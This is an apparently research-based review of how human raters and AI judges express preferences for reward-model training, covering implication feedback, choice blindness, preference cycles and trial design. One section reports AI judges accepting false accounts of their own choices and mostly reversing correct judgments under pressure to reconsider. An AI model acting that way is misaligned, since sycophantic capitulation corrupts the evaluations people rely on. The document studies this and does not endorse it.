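The accuracy figures are also somewhat doubtful. The paper describes θ̄ as an average over every choice after which a quality appeared, but doesn't say whether the test excludes the edits attached to the choice it is predicting. If it includes them, the choice leaks into its own prediction, because the suggestions on the screen depend on which option the person picked. Any leak can't be very large, or affirming inferences would probably have raised accuracy on films as well.

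It's also unclear from the study whether editing is a good use of a rater's time. Responding to three inferences after each of 20 choices adds 60 small judgments, and the researchers didn't compare this with asking for more choices, which might have improved the predictions as much.

Raters haven't yet tried the method on chatbot answers. The researchers did use it to list 15 qualities of these answers, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but the qualities captured only 6 percent of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. Several also overlap, such as conciseness and efficiency, so a rater who edits one may leave the other wrong. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set μ for each new kind of material. For chatbot answers, the pilot should probably also check whether raters recognize their own reasons in the list.

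### Teaching people to choose the way a model assumes

A developer can also keep the model as it is and change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid.

Suppose the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is five moves away. In Clip A, it makes three moves straight toward the goal. In Clip B, it makes three moves in the opposite direction and collects two coins, which it can't collect again.

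| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored in the clip | −3 | −1 |
| Most points it could still score | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible total | 45 | 41 |
| Loss compared with the best route from the start | 0 | 4 |

Clip B is better by partial return, which is the points scored in the clip, while Clip A is better by regret, which is the loss in the last row. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model's curve, people who judge by partial return will choose B 88 percent of the time, and people who judge by regret will choose A 98 percent of the time.

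Most developers assume that raters judge clips by partial return. If a rater instead judges by regret and chooses A, a program built on that assumption has to explain the choice by what happened within the clip, and it might infer that the rater dislikes coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people follow one model or the other. In each case, a control group judged clips without being steered.

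Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they chose, but were not instructed to use it. Others learned to calculate one of the two and practiced with feedback. The third approach only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

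| Intervention | Target | People (steered / control) | Choices fit the target better? | Learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
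| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

To judge the learned rewards, the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices, worked out how a van following it would behave, and checked how often the van came close to the best possible score. They compared the results by eye and ran no significance tests.

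The last two columns don't always match, because choices that fit a preference model well can still be poor training data. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial return model, which can't always distinguish between different reward functions.

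### Why regret training did not carry over

Training people on the same game they will judge has little practical use, because the training requires knowing the point values. The researchers therefore trained another group on the delivery van game, then had them judge a different game with new point values, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Training in partial return still changed their choices, but training in regret did not.

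The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate than partial return. It requires finding the best possible route from wherever the clip ends. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves less able to work out the quantity they were taught (4.6 against 6.0).

There was also less to gain from training people. Regret already fitted the untrained control group's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained in it. Regret seems closer to how people judge these clips, so it may be more sensible to change the model's assumption than to train people. People in the original game also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 and those trained in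 regret 6.3, so some people were recording choices they did not agree with.

The trained groups' good fit is also less impressive because their final question was which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", depending on the group. A person can answer either question by arithmetic, without consulting any preference.

Changing the question takes far less effort than training, but it may not work as intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, ten people per group answered reworded questions, and neither wording reliably had its intended effect. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to steer people toward a third model based on changes in the expected total, but it significantly shifted their choices toward the regret model instead.

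All the groups except those in the display experiment were very small. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, up to 500 per group, although the choices came from only nine or ten people. The researchers also dropped many participants who failed checks of attention and understanding. In the training experiment in the original game, this removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Part of the difference between groups may therefore be due to who remained.

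### A displayed number is not always an implication

The display experiment looks most like implication feedback, because people saw a number and were free to ignore it. But the researchers calculated that number from point values they had written and taught to the participants, not from the participants' judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for this reason. In real labeling, nobody knows the reward function in advance, and people collect the choices to find it.

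A developer could replace the known values with estimates from the rater's earlier choices. The number displayed would then be a true implication of those choices, but showing it would also create a feedback loop. Suppose the program overestimates the value of a coin at 4 points and therefore displays a score of 5 for Clip B and −3 for Clip A. A rater who trusts the display would choose B, which would reinforce the estimate. The rater's choices would fit the model better and better while the error remained.

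To break the loop, the program could record each choice before displaying anything to the rater, and use only those first choices to check the estimate. If the rater objects after seeing the scores, that is useful evidence that the estimate is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models compares single answers, where there is no difference between partial return and regret. The two do differ when raters judge agents partway through long tasks. For example, one coding agent may have passed three easy tests while another has passed none but has found the underlying bug. If the developer asks only "Which is better?", raters must decide for themselves whether to reward results so far or good decisions, and they may decide differently from pair to pair. Telling them which to reward should reduce this inconsistency, whichever preference model the developer uses.

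### Explaining why a question is being asked

A program can also show people which of their preferences it is still uncertain about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks people to compare pairs of movements. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to other people. The program looks for such neglected features in the demonstrations and asks people to compare movements that differ in them. It can introduce these questions with a message that describes its uncertainty and asks the person to focus on that feature.

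Twelve people tested the system in simulation. The researchers told them the goals, which were to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to keep it away from the laptop and the human. Each person tried four versions of the system, with and without explanations and with and without better-targeted questions. In each version, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Both features significantly improved how well the program recovered the intended goals, and they worked better together than separately.

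Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload. But they didn't significantly increase participants' sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant said that "getting a cue about which feature to attend to is helpful". Another wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others, and a third liked balancing the features without guidance.

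The improvement comes partly from what people noticed and partly from how the program interprets their answers. When it gives an explanation, it treats the answer as if the person had considered only the named feature. In the study with people, the researchers specified which feature the program should treat as uncertain, so the explanations were always right. An automatic diagnosis would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

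Narrowing attention also has a drawback. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when only one feature was uncertain, explanations helped during the early questions, but performance declined as more answers came in. If every answer is about distance from the human, the program learns that distance matters but not how much tilt a person would accept for more distance. The same could happen if a rater were told, "We're unsure how much you care about tone. Please focus on tone." A few such questions would be useful, but raters should be free to weigh everything in most comparisons, because the reward model most needs information about trade-offs.

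### Contradictions that the edits contain

None of these experiments counted cycles or other contradictions among a person's preferences. Balzer and colleagues measured accuracy against real results. Sengupta and Te'eni came closest to measuring coherence, but they measured cognitive control, which is how closely a person's judgments fit a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well preferences fit a rule the researchers chose, as well as the quality of the learned rewards. Merker and colleagues measured how well the program recovered goals it should have learned. *From Weights to Words* measured prediction and approval. Its participants could edit the reasons for their choices but not the choices themselves, so any cycles among those choices would have remained.

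The edits could still expose another kind of contradiction. Someone might affirm "You love action intensity" after one choice and change the same quality to "prefer to skip" after another. With the values used earlier, these average to zero, so the program treats the person as indifferent, which is inconsistent with both edits. The person may have clicked carelessly, or they may love action in comedies and hate it in war films.

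A program could show the two edits together, next to the choices that led to them, and ask the rater what they meant. It could do the same when edits conflict with choices. Suppose a rater says that brevity doesn't matter but has picked the shorter answer in 18 of 20 pairs. They might decide that brevity matters after all, change some of the choices, or explain that the shorter answers were also more accurate. If they give that explanation, the developer would know to look for pairs in which the longer answer is more accurate and ask about those next.

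## Testing whether more consistent judgments are also better

Suppose the correct ranking of three answers is A, B, C, and a rater gets one comparison wrong by choosing C over A. The other two judgments are right, but all three form a cycle. A program points out the cycle, and the rater reverses one judgment. Reversing the wrong one makes all three right, while reversing either of the others produces a consistent ranking in which only one judgment is right. If the rater picks at random, the judgments become consistent but less accurate on average, with 5/9 of them right compared with 6/9 before the review.

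Every reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review improves accuracy only if raters reverse a mistaken judgment more than half the time. Random picks fall short of that. If one judgment in five is wrong, four cycles in five contain one mistake among their three judgments and the rest contain two, so a random pick is mistaken 40 percent of the time. The table applies this to a large batch of triples, including those without cycles.

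| | Transitive triples | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 84% | 80.0% |
| Raters reverse a judgment at random | 100% | 78.9% |
| They pick a mistake half the time | 100% | 80.0% |
| They pick a mistake three quarters of the time | 100% | 82.7% |
| They always pick a mistake | 100% | 85.3% |

All four kinds of review score perfectly on transitivity, so that measure alone can't show which is better. Even the best removes only about a quarter of the errors, because most errors never create a cycle.

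The experiments with gambles can't show which row real people belong in, because a preference between gambles has no correct answer to compare it with.

### Corrections by software and by people

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), 18 graduate students compared five compact cars in pairs using the analytic hierarchy process. A program then corrected their judgments to remove cycles, such as preferring car A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the students felt that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better, and Linares concluded that removing intransitivity may not be worth the effort.

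This is weak evidence because it comes from 18 students, and it doesn't show that the more consistent judgments were worse. But the result is to be expected, because a program can't determine from the judgments alone which one the student would take back.

One might expect corrections that people choose themselves to work better, because people know things about their own judgments that the software doesn't. Linares suggested repeating the experiment with corrections of this kind, and Ishizaka and Antoniades did so with 62 participants, who used the software that points out the most inconsistent comparison first. In one task, participants compared ways of traveling to Gatwick Airport, which is a matter of preference. In the other, they compared how close five British cities are to Portsmouth, which has a correct answer.

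Participants whose judgments were too inconsistent ended up with three rankings: the original, their own revision and an automatic correction. They chose the one that best represented their view, without knowing how the researchers had calculated each.

| Ranking | Average error, distances | Chosen as best, distances | Chosen as best, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 12 | 12 |
| Revised by the participant | 0.045 | 18 | 13 |
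| Corrected automatically | 0.070 | 4 | 14 |

The errors are on a scale where the five cities' scores add up to 1. Everyone who went through the interactive correction became more consistent, but their average error barely changed. The automatic correction increased it by about half. So the reply is partly right, since people's own revisions avoided this increase but improved accuracy little. There was little room for improvement because the average scores already put the cities in the correct order.

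The travel results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people recognize their own corrections as improvements. Participants chose each of the three rankings about equally often, as they would have if they couldn't tell the rankings apart.

Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, compared three rankings for each of the first 31 participants to see which came closest to the true distances. The original ranking was closest for 20 people, their own revision for 9 and the automatic correction for 2. However, 13 of the 31 made no revisions, so their original and revised rankings were identical. These participants may account for many of the 20, so the counts are not strong evidence that revision does harm.

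### Consistent answers built on an arbitrary number

Judgments can also be consistent from the start and still have little basis. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then gave the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy one. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The starting number, or anchor, moved all the prices up or down without changing their order.

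Another of their experiments included something much like implication feedback. The researchers played 132 people an unpleasant noise and asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. After naming each price, they indicated on a computer whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more. If their replies didn't fit the price, the computer showed them the conflict and prompted them to reconsider.

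The checks did not remove the effect of the anchor. People who had started with 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not shrink over nine rounds. Within each group the prices looked sensible, rising with the length of the noise in almost the same proportions.

These prices would have passed most of the usual checks. They were consistent with one another, stayed roughly stable from round to round, and rose predictably with duration. Checking whether people agreed wouldn't have exposed the problem either. When the researchers ran auctions in small groups, bids within each group drew closer together, but groups given different starting numbers did not converge. The researchers could detect the arbitrariness only because they had assigned the starting numbers at random.

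Ariely and colleagues therefore warn against treating consistency as a sign of settled preferences, because transitivity "may only reflect the fact that consumers remember earlier choices". A rater who has just read their own ranking could likewise make consistent choices by remembering it.

The finding is less worrying for choices between answers than for scores. In another experiment with noises, people given higher anchors demanded more money to listen, but they did not rank the noise as more annoying when they compared it with things like missing a bus. Similarly, a rater's first score in a batch of replies may raise or lower all the later scores without changing which reply the rater prefers.

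Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these results. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe one replication that found no effect on any of six products, and field experiments with weak or null effects. Their own three experiments and their pooled analysis found strong effects, although they could not explain why the size varied so much between studies. Another attempt to repeat the noise experiment also seemed to fail, but according to Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, its estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or larger than in the original.

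In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) reported evidence of tampering in the data of a different paper, which Ariely co-wrote in 2002. Their analysis doesn't concern the pricing experiments, but it is a reason to base the case for anchoring on the independent replications.

### Raters who defended a choice they had not made

An implication screen starts with a statement of what the person chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when that statement is false. Fifty paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone, with a question about why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better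 one."

Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91 percent. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it in experiments with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. One of Wu's raters had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the devil. The page then showed a reply stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

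That example isn't typical. Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they seemed to describe.

| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Raters clearly adopted the false choice in about a fifth of cases. In a third, they kept describing the answer they had liked, as if they remembered it but hadn't noticed that the page showed a different one. AI models sorted most of the cases, and the categories require some interpretation.

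Eleven raters objected at least once. Another nine noticed the switch but didn't mention it until a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed it was a software error, or thought that objecting wasn't part of the job.

The raters may have had only weak preferences from the start. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so we can't tell people who forgot a firm choice from people who never had one. The page also showed only one answer, while many labeling tools show both. Showing all the answers in a cycle should make a false statement easier to catch.

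### AI judges given a false report of their choice

Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account of their choice no more than 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent of the time.

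This test is easier than the human one, because the model's original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models record only their choice, without reasons, acceptance of false reports rose significantly in four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still caught nearly all of them.

Models gave in far more often to open pressure than to a false report. In another version, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received this version without a coding error, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer judges may behave differently. But a developer who asks an AI judge to "reconsider" a cycle should expect it to change something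 even if it had made no mistake.

### What false labels do to a reward model

Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on labels with a known share swapped at random. As that share rose, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank. The gap halved at about 16 percent swapped labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped. It fell by 4.5 points with 30 percent swapped and by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing, with 50 percent.

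The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the difference. Suppose raters choose A over B 90 percent of the time. If a program swaps a fifth of the labels at random, A wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, of the records. In this model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so it falls by about half, from 2.2 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. A smaller gap does no harm by itself if the order of the answers stays the same.

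But the order did change for many pairs. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the smaller reward model ordered about 20 percent of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. If accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, roughly 12 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8 percent from wrong to right. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would miss most of these changes.

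False labels did the most damage on close calls. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Raters are also most likely to contradict themselves on close calls, and so to revise those answers. If a screen pushes those revisions in the wrong direction, it could do more harm than the same number of random errors.

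Wu checked the practical effect by generating 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selecting the reply each reward model scored highest. With half the labels swapped, the selected replies were no better than random ones, as scored by the model trained on clean labels. The corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of replies grew, which is unavoidable because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

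In the experiment with people, the program recorded each choice before it swapped the answers, so the labels were still the raters' own. The two halves of the study together therefore don't show that 91 percent of preference data could be false. A false label would get into the data only if the rater then changed the record, which an implication screen prompts raters to do.

### Whether people would accept a false implication

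A ranking is a conclusion drawn from many choices. Raters might scrutinize it more than a reminder of a single choice, or they might scrutinize it less because they don't remember stating it. Wu's experiment doesn't show which is true. The closest evidence comes from political surveys.

Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked voters how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left from the right. By sleight of hand, the researchers replaced some of the answers of 113 people with ones that favored the other side. They asked each person to explain roughly four of the altered answers, and people corrected 22 percent of these. Each voter and a researcher then added up the answers to see which side they favored. For 92 percent of people, the total favored the side opposite the one they had started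 on, and all of them accepted the total as their own.

The total followed correctly from false answers. After discussing it, people moved their stated voting intention toward it by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among 47 people whose answers the researchers had not changed. One in ten switched sides.

People who accept a false answer as their own don't always change their later views to match it. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to look more moderate (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). Participants corrected 12 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and 94 percent of participants gave reasons for the false overall score. But their later ratings of each candidate's competence were no more moderate than a control group's. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no change in voting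 intentions in Argentina either (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Their participants were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, so a drop in confidence might help to flag a false implication.

In the American study, 90 percent of people in the control group justified their true overall score, compared with the 94 percent who justified a false one. This matters for testing implication feedback because it means that people's willingness to endorse a summary is almost no evidence that the summary is right. The online experiment with film preferences had a milder version of the problem, since people preferred summaries that predicted their choices hardly any better.

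Part of the explanation may be demand effects, which occur when participants guess what a researcher wants and act accordingly. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Keeney and others in which people ranked some options, went through a formal analysis of their preferences, and then ranked the options again. Eighty percent changed their ranking, mostly toward the one calculated in the analysis. They may have learned something from the analysis, but they may also have assumed that the experts' formula was right or that the researchers wanted them to follow it.

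Demand effects threaten nearly every result about implication feedback, because people who are shown an implication may infer that they are expected to respond to it. Neutral wording helps but can't remove this effect. Hiding how each ranking was produced, as Ishizaka and Antoniades did, is stronger protection. Showing people a false ranking as a control is also stronger, and is similar to Nielsen and Rehbeck's use of absurd rules in their study of rules of choice. If people revise their answers as readily to fit a false ranking as a true one, their revisions toward the true one are poor evidence that they learned anything from it.

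### A trial with four groups

For each of several prompts, raters would first compare every pair of answers from a set of four. The program would then assign the raters at random to four groups.

| Group | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No second look | An unrelated task of about the same length |
| Second look | Raters see their own choices again and can change any of them |
| True implications | The same, plus the ranking that the choices imply and any cycles |
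| False implications | The same, plus a ranking with two neighboring answers exchanged |

The most important comparison is between raters who take a second look at their judgments and raters who are shown the true implications of them. If both groups improve equally, the developer can skip computing the implications and just ask raters to check their work.

False rankings should be only slightly wrong, since anyone would reject an absurd one. If a rater's choices imply the order A, B, C, D, the program might display A, C, B, D, which conflicts only with the choice of B over C. It should swap answers that the rater found close, so that giving in is about as easy as it is in the group shown true rankings. If raters changed 40 percent of the choices that conflict with a true ranking and 30 percent of those that conflict with a false one, most of the revisions in the true-ranking group would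 look like compliance.

Because this group sees false rankings, raters should agree in advance to take part in a study that may display inaccurate information. When the study ends, they should be told exactly what was false. Debriefing them sooner would spoil the later measurements. The prompts should avoid politics, health and any other topic where a shifted opinion could matter, because Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which false feedback changed political attitudes for at least a week. None of this group's revised judgments should go into training data.

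A trial like this needs four outcomes, because each can improve for a bad reason.

Coherence should be measured on new prompts that nobody has reviewed, to test whether the review taught raters to judge more coherently. Most of the cycles returned within weeks for the students who reconsidered their retirement investments, which suggests that it may not.

Measuring repeat agreement requires a second session at least a week later. Raters would judge some of the same pairs again, with the sides swapped and without seeing their earlier answers. The developer should check whether the new answers to revised choices match the revisions or the originals. If they usually match the originals, the revisions were probably a response to the screen. Repeating the judgments can't detect a shift that lasts, though, as happened with the prices for unpleasant noises.

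To test held-out prediction, the developer would fit scores or a reward model to each group's final judgments and use them to predict raters' new choices on other prompts. Raters must not revise these test choices in any group, or the predictions could look more accurate only because revision had made the choices easier to predict. The developer should also count how many individual predictions change, because Wu's results show that many can change while overall accuracy stays about the same.

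The last outcome is accuracy on prompts with a known answer, such as a calculation or a bug that a test can confirm. It is the only one of the four outcomes that can show that raters' judgments became more accurate. It provides little evidence about prompts that are matters of taste, but including both kinds would at least show whether the screen helps when there is a right answer.

Developers who rely on AI judges can run the same trial much more cheaply. A single judge can go through all four versions with the same prompts, because each conversation can start afresh, with no memory of the other versions. The results would apply to that judge and not to human raters.

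### How many judgments the trial needs

People in the study of memory use repeated 68 percent of their choices. Suppose implication feedback raised this to 75 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about this many independent repeats:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For proportions of 0.68 and 0.75, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.218 + 0.188) / 0.0049, or about 650 repeats per group. This assumes the developer named one main comparison in advance. Testing three comparisons with a correspondingly stricter threshold would take about 870 repeats per group.

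The repeats won't be independent, however, because some raters are steadier than others. If each rater judges m repeated pairs and the correlation between results from the same rater is r, the developer has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. The table uses r = 0.1, which is a guess until a pilot study provides a better estimate.

| Repeats per rater | Total repeats per group | Raters per group |
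|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 910 | 182 |
| 20 | About 1,880 | 95 |
| 40 | About 3,180 | 80 |

Going from 20 to 40 repeats per rater adds 1,300 judgments to each group and saves only 15 raters. Around 20 repeats is a reasonable compromise and requires about 380 raters for all four groups, plus extra to allow for people who don't return.

Even this many repeats may be too few, because a seven-point rise is optimistic. Suppose one judgment in five is wrong and raters repair every cycle perfectly, so that their reviewed judgments go from 80 to 85 percent right. If they are as careless as before in the second session, their new answers would match the reviewed ones just 71 percent of the time, up from 68. Detecting that difference would take about 3,200 independent repeats per group. Agreement would rise to 75 percent only if raters also became more careful in their later judgments.

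Accuracy poses the same problem, but here the developer can do something about it. If raters reviewing a cycle pick the mistaken judgment three quarters of the time, accuracy across all judgments rises by less than three percentage points, and detecting that takes about 3,300 judgments per group. Most of those judgments were never in a cycle, so a cycle screen gives raters no reason to revise them. The developer can instead assign raters to groups after the first round and compare accuracy only on triples that were cycles before the review. Among these, the share of correct judgments would rise from 60 to 77 percent. If we ignore differences between raters, about 40 cycles per group would be enough to detect that rise, and finding them would take roughly 250 triples.

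## Handling contradictions that remain after review

Some raters will see a cycle in their own choices and leave it unresolved. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment with gambles, people left unresolved 17 percent of their transitivity conflicts and more than a third of their conflicts overall. The developer still has to decide what goes into the training data, and that depends on why the rater left the cycle alone.

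A contradiction may remain because the answers are nearly tied. The rater may also lack a fact, such as whether a court case cited in one answer exists. They may care about several qualities but have no fixed way to weigh them, so accuracy outweighs clarity in one pair but not in the next. Or they may understand transitivity and reject it for these answers, perhaps because a short answer is fine on its own but looks evasive beside a thorough one.

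A few follow-up questions could help to separate these reasons, though no experiment seems to have tested them.

| Question | Reply | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would a small improvement to one answer settle it? | Yes | Near tie |
| Is there a fact you could look up that would settle it? | Yes | Missing information |
| What mattered most in each pair? | Something different each time | No fixed exchange rate |
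| Does the better answer depend on what it appears beside? | Yes, and it should | Rejection of the rule |

The question about a small improvement is a standard test in philosophy for telling indifference from incomparability. Someone who is indifferent between two $20 bills will take whichever comes with an extra cent. Someone torn between careers in law and music will probably still be torn if the law firm offers another $100 a year. niplav formally defines indifference as each option being at least as good as the other, and incomparability as neither being at least as good. A developer should record indifference as a tie and incomparability as a missing answer.

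### Ties, further judgments and other overseers

Recording near ties as ties instead of choices may make no difference to a Bradley–Terry reward model. During training, the penalty for a choice equals the penalty for a tie between the same two answers, minus half the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the gaps are A − B, B − C and C − A, which add up to zero. The complete cycle therefore has the same effect on training as three ties, and both pull the three scores together. Ties are still worth recording so that later readers of the data can tell an indifferent rater from one with three firm preferences.

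AI judges rarely declare ties. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four models to judge pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models declared a tie in 2.4 to 7.3 percent of direct comparisons, but gave both answers the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time when scoring them separately. A developer could therefore use separate scores to check whether a cycle in an AI judge's preferences reflects a near tie.

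More judgments help when the cycle comes from noise, but close preferences need dozens of repeats, and people remember their earlier answers. If the rater lacks a fact, helping them find it is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways for people to check preference data before training a reward model. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. Notes on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. The same people used all three methods, each on a different dataset. Differences between the datasets can't explain the largest gain, because models trained on them before the checks differed by at most 0.6 points.

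Sending the item to another overseer makes sense when the first one lacks expertise. It is less useful when the first is torn between accuracy and tone, since the second will only weigh the two in their own way. Combining votes can also produce a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, even when no individual's preferences contain one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses several AI judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are, so the judges can be weighted differently. But if the estimate is based on how often judges agree, it will treat a sincere minority view as an error.

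### Rewriting the guideline

Sometimes the rater's reasons show that the instructions are unclear. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that compares both the verdicts and the reasons of an AI judge and a human. If the reasons differ, the system adds the case to a set used to revise the guideline, even when the verdicts match. It leaves out cases where the reasons agree, to protect the parts of the guideline that already work.

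A guideline can also have overseers judge one quality at a time. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), an AI judge compared answers to 100 prompts, using either a whole checklist at once or one item at a time. Judging items separately reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them. So conflicting criteria can't fully explain the cycles, unless a single checklist item also contains several criteria.

A new guideline replaces the rater's trade-off with the developer's. That is appropriate for a safety policy, but not when the developer wants to learn what people prefer.

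### Giving judgments less weight, or none

When the choices A over B, B over C, and C over A form a cycle, together they push the three scores toward being equal. Halving the weight of all three choices only weakens that push. Halving the weight of C over A alone gives A the highest score, which in effect overrules that choice. The developer needs a reason for that, such as low agreement when the pair is judged again.

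If a developer drops the whole cycle, the scores are determined by other data. This is appropriate when a rater says they can't judge the answers. But a developer who drops every unresolved cycle loses the hard cases, and excluding inconsistent raters can change the majority's verdict, as the PluriHarms data showed.

*ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train AI judges. This may help little when cycles are rare. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 33 to 50 percent of documents had at least one cycle, but eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles could produce these figures. The researchers then ranked the summaries after removing the fewest choices needed to break every cycle. For three of the four judges, this did no better than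 counting wins.

The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst case, 30.4 percent of triples were cycles, while random guessing would produce about 25 percent. Removing a few choices can't fix judgments this inconsistent, so the developer should discard them all or start again with another judge.

### A model that can represent a cycle

If a rater understands a preference cycle, defends it and repeats it later, the developer can use a model that represents it. Such a model can give each answer two numbers, which can place the answers around a circle, instead of a single score, which can only rank them from best to worst.

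Under the model's rule, an answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, each answer is a third of a turn clockwise from the one before, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

To get the probability of each preference, the model multiplies the two answers' distances from the center by the sine of the angle between them, then applies the logistic function, as the Bradley–Terry model does. For answers a third of a turn apart, the sine is 0.87. If every answer is one unit from the center, each preference in the cycle has a probability of 70 percent. At two units, the product is four times as large and the probability is 97 percent.

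The same model can represent an ordinary ranking. With A at 12 o'clock, B at 1 and C at 2, A beats B and C, and B beats C.

Because of this flexibility, the model will represent accidental cycles as faithfully as considered ones, and the developer has no best answer to train toward. A chatbot that gave A, B and C a third of the time each would win half of its comparisons against any one of them, which is the best guarantee available, but a developer may not want it to choose at random between an accurate answer and a cautious one.

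### How Skywork-Reward-V2 finds conflicting labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million preference pairs, too many for people to review, so it narrowed the search in three ways.

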